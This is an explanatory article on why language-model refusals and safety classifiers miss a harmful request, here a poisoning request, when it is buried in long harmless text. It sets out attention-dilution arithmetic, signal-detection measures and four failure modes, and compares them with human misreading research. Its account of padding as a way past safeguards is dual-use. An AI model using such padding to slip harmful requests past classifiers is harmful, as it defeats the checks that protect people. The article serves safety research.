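# How distractor text degrades a language model's recognition of harmful intent

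## How a model recognises a harmful request, and four ways surrounding text can defeat it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt almost any written request, so their developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Many developers also run separate programs that check what users send and what the models answer. These safeguards usually catch a short, plainly worded harmful request, but they catch the same request less often when it sits inside a long harmless text. The reason is not obvious. Part of the decline may resemble a human reader skimming past an odd sentence, and part may come from how a model calculates the weight of each word relative to the others.

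*Distractor text* surrounds a request without changing what it asks for or how harmful it is. A fictional frame, or a user's claim to be a doctor, is not distractor text, because it bears on what the user wants and why. *Harmful intent* is the harmful aim a request states or implies, and a *refusal* is a model's decision not to give the requested help.

Suppose a user uploads forty pages of minutes from a residents' association, covering parking, drains and the summer party, and tells a chatbot to answer every question in them. One line on page 27 is a request for step-by-step instructions for poisoning a neighbour. Nothing else in the minutes relates to that request or gives it an innocent meaning.

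OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people, whatever the context. If a user wants forbidden help in the course of a permissible task, the model should decline that help and suggest another way to reach the permissible goal. So the chatbot should deal with the drains and the parking and decline the line on page 27. OpenAI also says that when a user may have pasted a long, innocuous message without reading it closely, the model should ask before acting on any instructions buried in it. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern other matters, such as teenage users and false premises. A program that checks the upload should label it unsafe, just as it would the one line alone.

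Actual behaviour can fall short of this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that no training process covers every context in which people use a model, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. Residents' minutes with a poisoning request on page 27 are presumably rare in training data. The same post describes monitoring and policy enforcement as further safeguards outside the model.

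### Tokens, refusal, classifiers and probes

Before a model processes the minutes, software cuts them into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. The forty pages become a little over 20,000 tokens, and the line on page 27 becomes about 20. For each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it revises layer by layer. In each layer, *attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, the MLP, transforms it. The activations at the last token of the input must contain whatever the model will use to choose the first word of its answer.

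Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further, on examples and feedback, to act as an assistant that declines some requests. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their further-trained versions. Its main tool was the *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Probes could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and further training did not systematically make this easier. In all 18 pairs, however, further training strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal words on harmful prompts, mostly near the end of the network. Recognising that a request is harmful and declining it are therefore at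 least partly separate steps, and a long text might interfere with either.

A *safety classifier*, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Many safety classifiers are themselves language models retrained for this job, so they rely on attention too. Developers have mostly trained and tested them on short texts. *AprielGuard* (2025), however, also tests its classifier on long, otherwise benign documents with malicious content scattered thinly through them, arguing that many risks do not show up in short snippets.

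### What a long text does to attention

Attention works through many parallel units called *heads*. In one head, the current token has a query vector q, and every token j that it can draw on has a key vector kⱼ. The score of token j is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length d:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

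The weights α are all positive and sum to one, so the head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a modest lead in score makes a large difference in weight. For example, a token that scores 3 points above another gets e³, or about 20, times as much weight.

Now take a head in which m request tokens all score g points above n filler tokens, which all score the same. The request's share of the attention is

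A = m·eᵍ / (m·eᵍ + n)

With 20 request tokens and a gap of 3, the numerator is about 402. Among 200 filler tokens, the request gets 402/602 of the attention, or 67%. Among 20,000, it gets 402/20,402, or about 2%. Its share falls because there are more filler tokens, even though the request tokens' scores stay the same.

To keep the share constant, the gap has to grow. Solving the formula for g gives

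g = ln(n/m) + ln(A/(1 − A))

so every tenfold increase in filler calls for another 2.3 points of score.

| Filler tokens | Request's share at a gap of 3 | Gap needed for a 67% share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 17% | 5.3 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 7.6 |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) contains a proof for the more realistic case in which the filler scores vary at random. If the relevant token's score stays fixed, its share approaches zero as the text grows. To keep the share constant, the score must again rise with the logarithm of the number of distractors. Random variation lowers the share somewhat, because a few filler tokens score high by chance and the exponential magnifies them. If the filler scores in the example follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 1, the relevant token's share falls from 67% to roughly 55%.

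All this is calculated for one idealised head, not measured. Real models have hundreds of heads or more, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) points out that different heads need different corrections for length. Some heads also give much of their weight to "attention sinks", tokens such as the opening marker that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this fixed loss of attention does more harm in a longer text. The logarithmic correction is a special case. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed that the correction a head needs depends on how many other tokens score close to the top one. In two tests on real models, the best-fitting correction was not proportional to the logarithm of length.

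*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a smaller share of attention does not necessarily change what a layer passes on. If the filler adds little to the output, a later normalisation step can scale a weak signal back up. The effect of a 2% share therefore depends on how much the filler adds.

Good evidence that the effect can harm a working model comes from research outside safety. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to name the one document in its input that answers a question. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. At 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, the model almost never named the right one. Individual heads still ranked it first more often than the model named it, so the model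 failed to use some of the information it had. After the researchers scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and let fewer documents compete for attention, correct answers on one test set rose from 0.2% to 20%.

Scaling attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length is an older idea. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) reports that it improved performance when a model had trained on short sentences and was then given long ones, but made no significant difference when the lengths matched. In the toy example, it would be a partial remedy. Multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the longer text's length divided by that of the shorter would raise the gap from 3 to about 5.5, and the request's share among 20,000 filler tokens from 2% to about 20%.

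### Recall, false alarms, sensitivity and threshold

Researchers measure a detector's verdicts with two rates, because attention shares don't measure them directly. *Unsafe recall* is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, combines the two. It treats a judge, human or machine, as having some amount of evidence for each item and saying "harmful" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the evidence separates harmful items from harmless ones. The *threshold*, or criterion, is how much evidence it takes before the judge says "harmful". The standard formulas are

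d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is unsafe recall. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2%) is about −2. A positive c means the judge is biased against the label "harmful".

Imagine two classifiers that perform identically on 100 harmful and 100 harmless short texts. Someone then pads every text with filler.

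| | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier, short texts | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Classifier A, padded texts | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Classifier B, padded texts | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Recall falls from 84% to 50% in both classifiers. Classifier A has become worse at telling the two kinds of text apart. Classifier B still tells them apart as well as before but flags less of both, which lowering the cut-off might fix. If a study reports only recall, readers can't tell which of these changes occurred.

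Classifier A's value in the c column has risen to 0.5, although A flags harmless texts exactly as often as before. The formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the harmful and the harmless items, and that midpoint has moved because the harmful items now look more harmless. The false alarm rate is a clearer sign of whether the threshold itself has moved.

Real systems differ in this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with nearly the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call an outside tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Some models in the paper's wider set of tests also simply preferred the word "No". This preference looks like a high threshold until the experimenter rewords the question so that "No" means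 "act".

Text around a request can also move the threshold while leaving sensitivity nearly unchanged. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's message. They counted a refusal as a "harmful" verdict. As the instructions went from vague to explicit, and then to explicit with a fallback rule, the average threshold (c) fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while sensitivity (d′) stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A system prompt tells the model what to do, so it is not distractor text, but the result makes it reasonable to ask whether pages of harmless minutes might also shift the threshold.

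### Four ways to fail

Say the chatbot answers the line on page 27. At least four different things may have gone wrong, and they call for different repairs.

*Misreading* means that the model never forms the harmful meaning, or forms a wrong one in its place. For example, it might process the poisoning request as a question about rats. It should then restate the line wrongly if asked, or give an answer that fits some other, innocent question. A probe on the activations at the line's own tokens should find little sign of harm. The topic of the surrounding text should matter more than its length, so a few suggestive words nearby could be more likely to cause a misreading than thirty pages on drains.

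In *dilution*, the model still represents the harmful meaning, but that meaning affects its decision less as harmless text is added. The attention arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Averaging a detector's score over all tokens is another, and it doesn't depend on attention. Recall typically falls gradually as filler grows while the false-alarm rate stays roughly constant, so d′ falls, as with classifier A. A probe should still respond at the request's own tokens but respond weakly at the token where the model makes its decision. Checking the text in short pieces, or artificially raising the weight on the request, should restore recall.

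A *threshold shift* leaves the evidence intact but raises the amount the judge needs to label a request harmful. Recall and the false alarm rate fall together while d′ holds steady, as with classifier B. An experimenter can detect this only with harmless test items that sometimes set off a false alarm, such as innocent questions with alarming words in them, because a false alarm rate that starts at zero cannot fall.

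In the last possibility, *recognition without refusal*, the model internally represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. This applies more to models that answer requests than to classifiers that only label them. Evidence for it would be that refusals drop in the long text while a probe, applied at the point where the answer begins, still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it does in the short text. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusal training, left the harmfulness signal fairly strong but weakened the later push to refuse, while others weakened both.

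Refusal counts cannot show which failure has occurred, because a model that recognises the harm but complies is scored the same as one that never recognised it. Recognition without refusal can therefore lower a d′ computed from refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their analysis does not directly measure whether a model recognises harmful requests. A successful probe shows that the model contains information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it. This limitation matters because probes could read harmfulness in base models before any refusal training. The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing, such as the weight on the request, and see whether the verdict changes. Two of these failures can also occur together.

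### Length and share

Adding filler to a harmful request makes the text longer and the harmful part a smaller share of it. A 50-word request makes up 10% of a 500-word text but only 1% of a 5,000-word text. To make up 10% of the longer text, the harmful passage would have to be 500 words long.

The attention formula depends only on the request's share of the tokens. If the request and filler tokens in the example both increase 100-fold, to 2,000 and 20,000, the request still gets 67% of the attention. If this dilution were the only effect, harmful intent would be no harder to recognise in a long text than in a short one with the same harmful share.

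Length can also do harm by itself, however. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that training data contain few examples of tokens that affect each other across long distances. In one large collection of web text, cut into windows of 2,048 tokens, fewer than a fifth of the token pairs that a model trains on are more than 1,024 tokens apart. The model therefore gets little training at those distances, whatever the text contains. If a conversation is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts part of it, according to OpenAI, and the model may never receive the request.

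The share of a prompt that is harmful does seem to matter in practice. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports tests of language models on toxic, offensive and hateful content in long prompts. Recall fell as the experimenters added harmless sentences. The models best balanced finding the harmful content against not flagging the rest when about a quarter of the prompt was harmful, and did worse at very low and very high shares. Simple dilution does not explain the decline at high shares, because performance would then keep improving as the harmful share rose.

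When recall falls as a text gets longer, the cause could be the length itself or the shrinking share of harmful content. To separate the two, *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of safety classifiers, compared a harmful passage padded with harmless text to a given length with the same passage repeated to fill that length. The repeated version stays 100% harmful, so any recall lost there is due to length, and any further loss in the padded version points to dilution. The control is imperfect because a passage repeated hundreds of times is an unusual text and gives the classifier hundreds of chances to catch it.

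## Readers who overlook a wrong word or keep a wrong reading

Psychologists have studied how people misread since at least 1981, mostly with trick questions and awkward single sentences. Their experiments show how readers misread even when they know both the language and the facts, which gives a standard for judging a model's failures.

### The Moses question

The best-known of these trick questions is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The usual answer is "two", though most people who give it know that in the Bible Noah took the animals aboard.

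The psychologists Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on the question in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then included four such questions. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis on such errors, explains that experimenters usually rule out ignorance by later asking each participant who sailed the Ark. Erickson and Mattson also had people read the questions aloud before answering. People still missed the error, so they had not simply skipped the name.

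Four questions are too few to give a precise rate. Many later experiments found that people missed about a third of the errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach used 40 questions, half of them distorted, and offered "can't say" as an answer to each. Their 98 students still answered 49% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong with them. Some of this was probably ignorance, because a separate group from the same student population knew the key facts only about 70% of the time. Carelessness explains less, because participants in later experiments made only slightly fewer of these errors when they could win or lose money on their answers.

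Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Adam, Abraham or Nixon. People missed the wrong name more often when it was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, cited by Büttner, people missed 29% of closely related wrong names and 16% of more distant ones.

### Why the wrong name gets through

The usual explanation is a *partial match*. According to *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996), a reader compares the terms of the question with what they remember about the Ark, and accepts the question once enough terms match. The animals and the Ark match exactly. Moses matches loosely, as another Old Testament figure, while Nixon hardly matches at all. How much overlap a reader requires depends on the situation. Accepting a partial match is sensible because people rarely phrase a question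 in the exact words in which the listener learned the answer.

Reder and Kusbit had reached this explanation in 1991 by testing three others. The first was that people notice the error and politely ignore it, which should make catching errors easier than ignoring them. But participants were faster and more accurate when told to answer the gist. The second was that people barely read the wrong name, but participants spent, if anything, longer on it when they missed the error than when they caught it. The third was that the right fact doesn't come to mind. Participants who studied the relevant facts just beforehand answered faster and more accurately, but they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% without the extra study.

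In this account, the reader takes in the word "Moses" but misreads the question as one about Noah. A reader who answers "two" may still register the mismatch to some degree. Beucler (2025), in *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, found lowered confidence even when people had very little opportunity to deliberate, a sign that they are sensitive to the error.

### Making the wrong word stand out

In 1988, Brédart and Modolo tested whether readers are more likely to notice a wrong name when the sentence emphasises it. Participants judged French statements true or false. Some statements emphasised the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Others emphasised something else, as in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". Linguists call these *cleft* sentences and the emphasised part the *focus*.

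The second form is also harder to parse, which alone could explain the difference. Brédart and Docquier therefore repeated the test in 1989 with underlining and capital letters instead of the cleft, and the results were similar.

| Kind of emphasis | Wrong name missed when emphasised | Wrong name missed when another word was emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Cleft sentence | 9.2% | 34.1% |
| Underlining and capitals | 13.5% | 31.7% |

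Raposo and Marques (2013) explain the difference by proposing that readers presume information outside the focus is true background and process its meaning only shallowly. To catch an error there, readers have to suppress that presumption. Grammar can have the same effect. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information in short expository paragraphs, such as the claim that doctors used rats (instead of leeches) for bloodletting. People detected 80% of false claims in main clauses but 69% in subordinate clauses, which present their content as incidental.

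Without false alarm rates, we cannot tell from these percentages whether emphasis changed people's sensitivity or only their threshold. Kamas and colleagues separated the two with signal detection analysis. In their first experiment, students studied correct sentences with NOAH, TWO or neither in capitals, and then answered questions. They missed 24% of the distortions when NOAH had been in capitals, 33% when TWO had been, and 29% when neither had been. Sensitivity did not differ significantly across conditions, and the researchers concluded that the capitals had shifted the threshold.

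The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference in threshold was also not statistically significant, and participants wrongly objected to only 3% or 4% of the sound questions, so a change would have been hard to detect. In a later experiment in the series, the capitals appeared in the question itself, and Büttner's summary of it reports a gain in sensitivity as well as a shift in threshold. Instructions also have mixed effects. When van Jaarsveld and colleagues stressed both speed and accuracy, participants missed 33% of the distortions. When the instructions stressed accuracy alone, participants missed only 18% but raised more false alarms.

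People seem reluctant to object. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, students chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the undistorted ones. Those averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 and a threshold (c) of about 0.8, a clear bias toward accepting the question. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and it counts students who lacked the relevant knowledge as having missed the error.

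### How much of a word's meaning readers keep

A true-or-false test requires the reader to know the story. Sturt and colleagues avoided this in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) by having people read a short text twice and report whether a word had changed. The text might say that Jamie really liked the cider, and on the second reading "cider" became "beer", a related word, or "music", an unrelated one. The first version put the focus either on the drink ("What Jamie really liked was the cider") or on Jamie ("It was Jamie who really liked the cider").

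According to the summary in *Hungarian Structural Focus* (Káldi, Szöllösi and Babarczy, 2021), readers usually noticed the change to an unrelated word whether or not the word was in focus. They also usually noticed a change to a related word when it was in focus, but were significantly more likely to miss it when it was not. When they missed it, they had apparently kept something like "a drink" and lost the detail. A second experiment set the focus with a preceding sentence instead of a cleft, and focus again helped readers detect changes. Context alone can therefore affect how precisely a reader represents a word.

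Focus does not always help readers notice or remember a word. In *Change detection*, a later study with the same kind of task, people reading in one language noticed nearly all the changes in every condition. Only bilinguals, who read the first version in English and the second in French, detected more of the changes that were in focus. Káldi and colleagues found that focus helped Hungarian readers remember a word from a five-sentence story immediately afterwards, but not two minutes later. Using a spoken version of the text-change task, Alison Sanford found that emphasizing one word with a cleft sentence can also weaken memory of other words.

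### When the surrounding words fit

The rest of a text can affect whether a reader notices a word by emphasizing it, but also by making it seem natural. In experiments from 1993, which Büttner also tabulates, Barton and Sanford gave people a short questionnaire about social issues that included a question about where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem when it was a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. A plane crash suggests many deaths, so a question about burial seems to fit, and readers don't stop to consider that survivors are alive.

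The researchers then added information to the scenario. Detection was 76% for the basic question and for versions with irrelevant information, but fell to 49% when the added information was about where people should be buried. The additions were very short, but this is the closest the Moses literature comes to testing distractor text. Extra words lowered detection when they supported the wrong interpretation, but apparently not when they were irrelevant. Sentence length also seems to matter little. Büttner varied the length of the sentence and the position of the wrong word, and neither had a significant effect.

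### A first reading that lingers

A sentence's grammar can mislead readers even when every word is correct. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer as the thing the man hunted. That leaves "ran" without a subject, so they have to start again. In the only grammatical reading, the deer ran into the woods while the man hunted something unnamed. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the confusion. Linguists call this a *garden-path sentence* because its opening leads the reader the wrong way.

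In 2001 Christianson and colleagues asked people who had read such sentences whether the man hunted the deer. Many said yes, keeping their first reading even though the grammar of the full sentence ruled it out. Readers of a similar sentence, "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", tended to believe both that Anna dressed the baby and that the baby played.

Readers who answered "yes" about the deer could have been making a reasonable guess, since a man who is hunting near a deer may well be hunting that deer. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024), a review of 21 direct tests of the theory that grew out of such findings, describes a Japanese experiment designed to rule out guesses of this kind. The wrong reading persisted there too.

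Readers can keep a wrong reading even after they have worked out the right one. An eye-tracking study in the review used sentences such as one that begins "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried" and then says that she gave "himself" about five days to reply. Readers slowed down at "himself", which they would do only if they had correctly made David's mother the subject of "grew" and "gave". In a second experiment, a sentence could be misread as saying that Frank had dried off a truck, when he had dried himself. Readers were then slower on the next sentence, about Frank drying himself, so the wrong reading had persisted.

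Frances also covers two studies that complicate this account. One recorded electrical activity in the brain and found a signal of reanalysis at the point where the sentence goes wrong. The signal was no weaker when people later answered incorrectly, so their errors did not come from making less effort. How plausible the wrong interpretation was did predict their answers. The other study, a Czech experiment, found that garden-path sentences also increased errors on questions about interpretations that the grammar had never allowed. Its author concluded that these sentences are simply hard, and that the first reading does not interfere in any special way.

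### Reading only as closely as the task requires

Ferreira and colleagues proposed in 2002 that ordinary comprehension is often just "good enough". Ferreira and Patson (2007) wrote that the comprehension system's job is to create representations "suitable for the task that the listener wants to perform". Usually that task is to give an appropriate reply, which rarely requires a full analysis of every sentence. On this account, the Moses illusion and the lingering misreading of the deer sentence occur because readers analyze a sentence only as fully as their task requires.

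The best support comes from studies that keep the sentences the same and change the task. In one, people read sentences about the maid of a princess "who scratched herself in public", which could describe either woman. They read these faster than versions with only one possible meaning, as if they had not decided which woman was meant. The difference appeared when they expected superficial questions afterwards, but disappeared when they expected to be asked who had scratched herself.

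Kamas and colleagues found a similar difference with Moses questions. Students who only had to watch for distortions caught 62% of them, while students who also had to answer the questions caught 40%. According to Büttner's summary, part of that gap again reflects the first group's greater readiness to object. Still, the gap is a human parallel to the difference between a safety classifier and a chatbot that also has to answer.

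Other results fit the theory less well. In a German study, people correctly judged whether sentences were plausible, which requires knowing who did what to whom, but made mistakes when asked directly who did what. The researchers attributed these mistakes to memory problems when answering the question, since people had understood the sentences well enough to judge their plausibility. A modelling study that reanalysed the data on the maid and the princess concluded that readers rarely leave such ambiguities unresolved, and that this accounts for only a minority of their errors.

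Frances found 531 works that cited the 2002 paper, but only 21 that tested its claims directly in healthy adults. The evidence was strongest for the claims that readers leave some ambiguities unresolved and that the task affects how deeply they read. It was weakest for claims about which shortcuts readers use. Frances also considers the theory too vague to be falsifiable, because its supporters can explain almost any reasonable result. The experiments are therefore a safer guide than the theory. They establish that competent readers misinterpret certain sentences, and that emphasis, a close fit with expectations and the reader's task affect how often they do so.

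### From one sentence to forty pages

Few of these experiments used anything longer than a paragraph, and those that did measured comprehension of small details. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* (Cook and Wei, 2019) describes experiments with short passages in which a later sentence calls an instrument by the wrong name, such as "cello" for what was earlier a violin. Readers slowed down at the wrong word, but less when the earlier instrument was a violin than when it was an oboe. An eye-tracking study found that readers lingered on the wrong word and were more likely to look back when the two mentions were in adjacent sentences, but it found no reliable effect when several sentences separated them.

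That is evidence that distance matters when a reader has to compare two parts of a text. The poisoning request on page 27 requires no such comparison, because its harmful aim is plain from the line itself. It also has no false name or misleading grammar. It stands out among pages about drains and parking, which makes it more like the Nixon example than the Moses one. The experiments on single sentences therefore give no reason to expect a human reader who reaches the line to misunderstand it. None of these experiments tested whether that reader would still be paying attention by page 27.

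A request would be easier to misread if it closely resembled the innocent text around it, like the question about burying plane-crash survivors.

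## Irrelevant facts and rare targets in human judgement

A reader can understand a harmful line and still judge the whole document mildly because the rest is harmless. Psychologists have studied something close to this since the 1970s, often by giving people short descriptions of strangers. In a separate set of experiments, people search for something rare, such as a gun in a suitcase, and miss it.

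### Irrelevant facts soften a judgement

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that irrelevant facts make people's predictions about strangers less extreme, which is called the *dilution effect*. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes an example from this work. People who were told only that a student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, drew strong conclusions about his grades. People who were also told facts that a separate group had rated useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants he kept, made predictions closer to the average, sometimes dramatically so.

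Tetlock and Boettger repeated the test with 160 students and added a more serious judgement. The students read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated from 1 to 11 how likely he was to be a child abuser, with 6 meaning as likely as anyone else. Some students read that David had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, others that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. Some students also read that he had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes.

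At least 80% of a pretest group had rated each of these extra facts worthless for the prediction. Most people in another group said that such facts did not suggest an average person. If they had, moving towards the middle would have been sensible. Half the students expected to explain their impressions afterwards in a taped interview, and the rest were promised confidentiality. The table gives the average distance of their answers from the midpoint, in scale points for David and grade points for the student.

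| | Telling facts only | With irrelevant facts | With contrary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| David, no interview | 2.35 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| David, interview expected | 2.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Grades, no interview | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Grades, interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Students who expected an interview gave the skiing accident and the jokes nearly as much influence as real evidence pointing the other way. Their written notes suggest that they worked harder to find a use for every fact they were given. One took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades. Expecting an interview did not make them timid in general, since their answers were no milder when they had only the informative facts.

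*The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that earlier studies had also found the effect in professional auditors, although accountability had not made it larger among them.

The effect was about the same size whether the informative facts were damning or reassuring. Irrelevant details made both the suspicious David and the kindly David seem more ordinary. This brought judgements of the two kinds of case closer together, which is a loss of sensitivity rather than a threshold shift.

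*The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) extends the finding to judgements of character. In four studies with 2,535 participants, irrelevant information made people's moral evaluations of both good and bad actors less extreme, and the effect was more robust for bad actors. This is close to the case of a harmful request surrounded by distractor text, though the participants were judging a person rather than deciding whether to refuse a request.

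### Adding and averaging

Suppose a judge scores each fact for how strongly it points to guilt. One fact scores 6 and three others score 0. A judge who adds the scores gets 6, with or without the three empty facts. A judge who averages them starts at 6 and drops to 1.5:

(6 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5

The two rules differ even more on weak evidence. If the second fact scores 2, adding raises the total from 6 to 8, while averaging lowers the verdict from 6 to 4. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) gives a courtroom example adapted from McKenzie, Lee and Chen. One witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob the bank. A second witness saw only a man of Smith's height and race. The second statement should make Smith's guilt slightly more likely, but people who hear it usually become less sure that he is guilty.

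Errors in judgement are easy to see when probability theory gives the right answer, as in an early experiment by Shanteau that Hotaling and colleagues describe. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back, and after every second bead people estimated the chance that it was the mostly white box. Each white bead multiplies the odds that it is by 7/3 and each red bead divides them by 7/3, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged. If both boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

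| Beads drawn so far | Correct probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84% | 60.6% |

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the correct rule here is additive. People's first estimates were too cautious, and they then lowered them after seeing uninformative pairs, as they would if they were averaging. Attention in a language model also averages, as do some machine detectors.

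The judge should score the residents' minutes by their worst line, and the highest of 6, 0, 0 and 0 is still 6. Averaging suits a question about a document's general character. People may answer that question by mistake when the task is to find one bad line.

### Faces and coloured pixels

Verbal descriptions leave room for interpretation, so two teams used pictures to test for dilution. Hotaling and colleagues blended photographs of two faces, supposedly the heads of the Jones and Smith families, and asked 19 students which man each blend resembled more. They blended the top and bottom halves separately, so that the top could be strong evidence for one man and the bottom weak evidence for the same man. In some trials the halves lined up. In others the researchers shifted them apart sideways, expecting students to judge each half separately and then deliberately combine the results.

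Students were right 91% of the time with aligned faces and 87% with shifted ones. They did worse with a shifted face that paired a strong half with a weak one than with the strong half alone. They did better with two aligned weak halves than with either half alone. The differences were small, and the researchers chose the comparison for shifted faces with a strong and a weak half after seeing the data. The weak half was also real evidence, unlike distractor text.

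Their explanation is that people looking at a shifted face switch between the halves, which amounts to averaging. If one half favours the right answer with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.75, switching gives 0.65. Combining the halves properly, by multiplying the odds, gives about 0.79 (the paper prints 0.81). In the version of their model that fitted best, students combined the halves properly some of the time when the face was aligned and never when it was shifted. Readers take in a long document piece by piece, which is more like looking at the shifted face, but the experiment didn't involve reading.

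In *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* (Kohl, Sauer and colleagues, 2024), participants watched a flickering grid of blue, orange and white pixels and decided whether blue or orange was more common. The more common colour made up 55% of the coloured pixels in easy trials and 52% in hard ones. The white pixels were truly uninformative and made up none of the grid, a sixth, a third or a half.

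Twenty-two people saw a grid of fixed size, in which white pixels replaced coloured ones. Another 25 saw a grid that always had 529 coloured pixels and grew to fit the white ones. As the share of white pixels rose from zero to half, high-confidence answers fell from 62% to 29% in the fixed grid and from 59% to 31% in the growing one. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed at first and then fell steadily, with no sign that the fall depended on the type of grid. Sensitivity also fell in a second experiment with 20 people who gave no confidence ratings.

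So the share of useless material mattered much more than the amount of useful evidence left in the display. The fixed grid is a rough human counterpart to part of Chen and colleagues' test of safety classifiers, since the useful share fell while the size stayed the same. Kohl and colleagues did not test the remaining case, a bigger grid with the same share of white.

Kohl and colleagues designed the experiments to test a theory that people keep three running tallies, for blue, for orange and for "neither". If the "neither" tally reaches its limit first, the person guesses, and a higher "neither" tally also lowers confidence. The results mostly fitted the theory, including a rise in errors among the fastest answers. The researchers accept that the white pixels might instead act as visual noise, or make it harder to attend to the coloured ones. They also put participants under time pressure,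 warning them after two seconds, so the results may have little bearing on someone reading at leisure.

### Do people assume that every fact matters?

If an experimenter mentions that a student keeps plants, a participant may reasonably assume the plants are relevant to the question. In ordinary conversation people try to say only what is relevant, a norm the philosopher Paul Grice described. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, argues that experiments routinely break this norm without telling participants, which makes people's judgement look worse than it is in natural settings.

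Igou and Bless tested the idea in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), using good or bad information about a product. They warned half the participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant, and those participants did not show the dilution effect. Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found weak support for the explanation at best. He also pointed out that the effect occurs outside the laboratory, for example in audits, where nobody has selected the facts to be helpful and some may be meant to deceive. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defended the original study and criticised Kemmelmeier's own explanation, which relied on people's motives.

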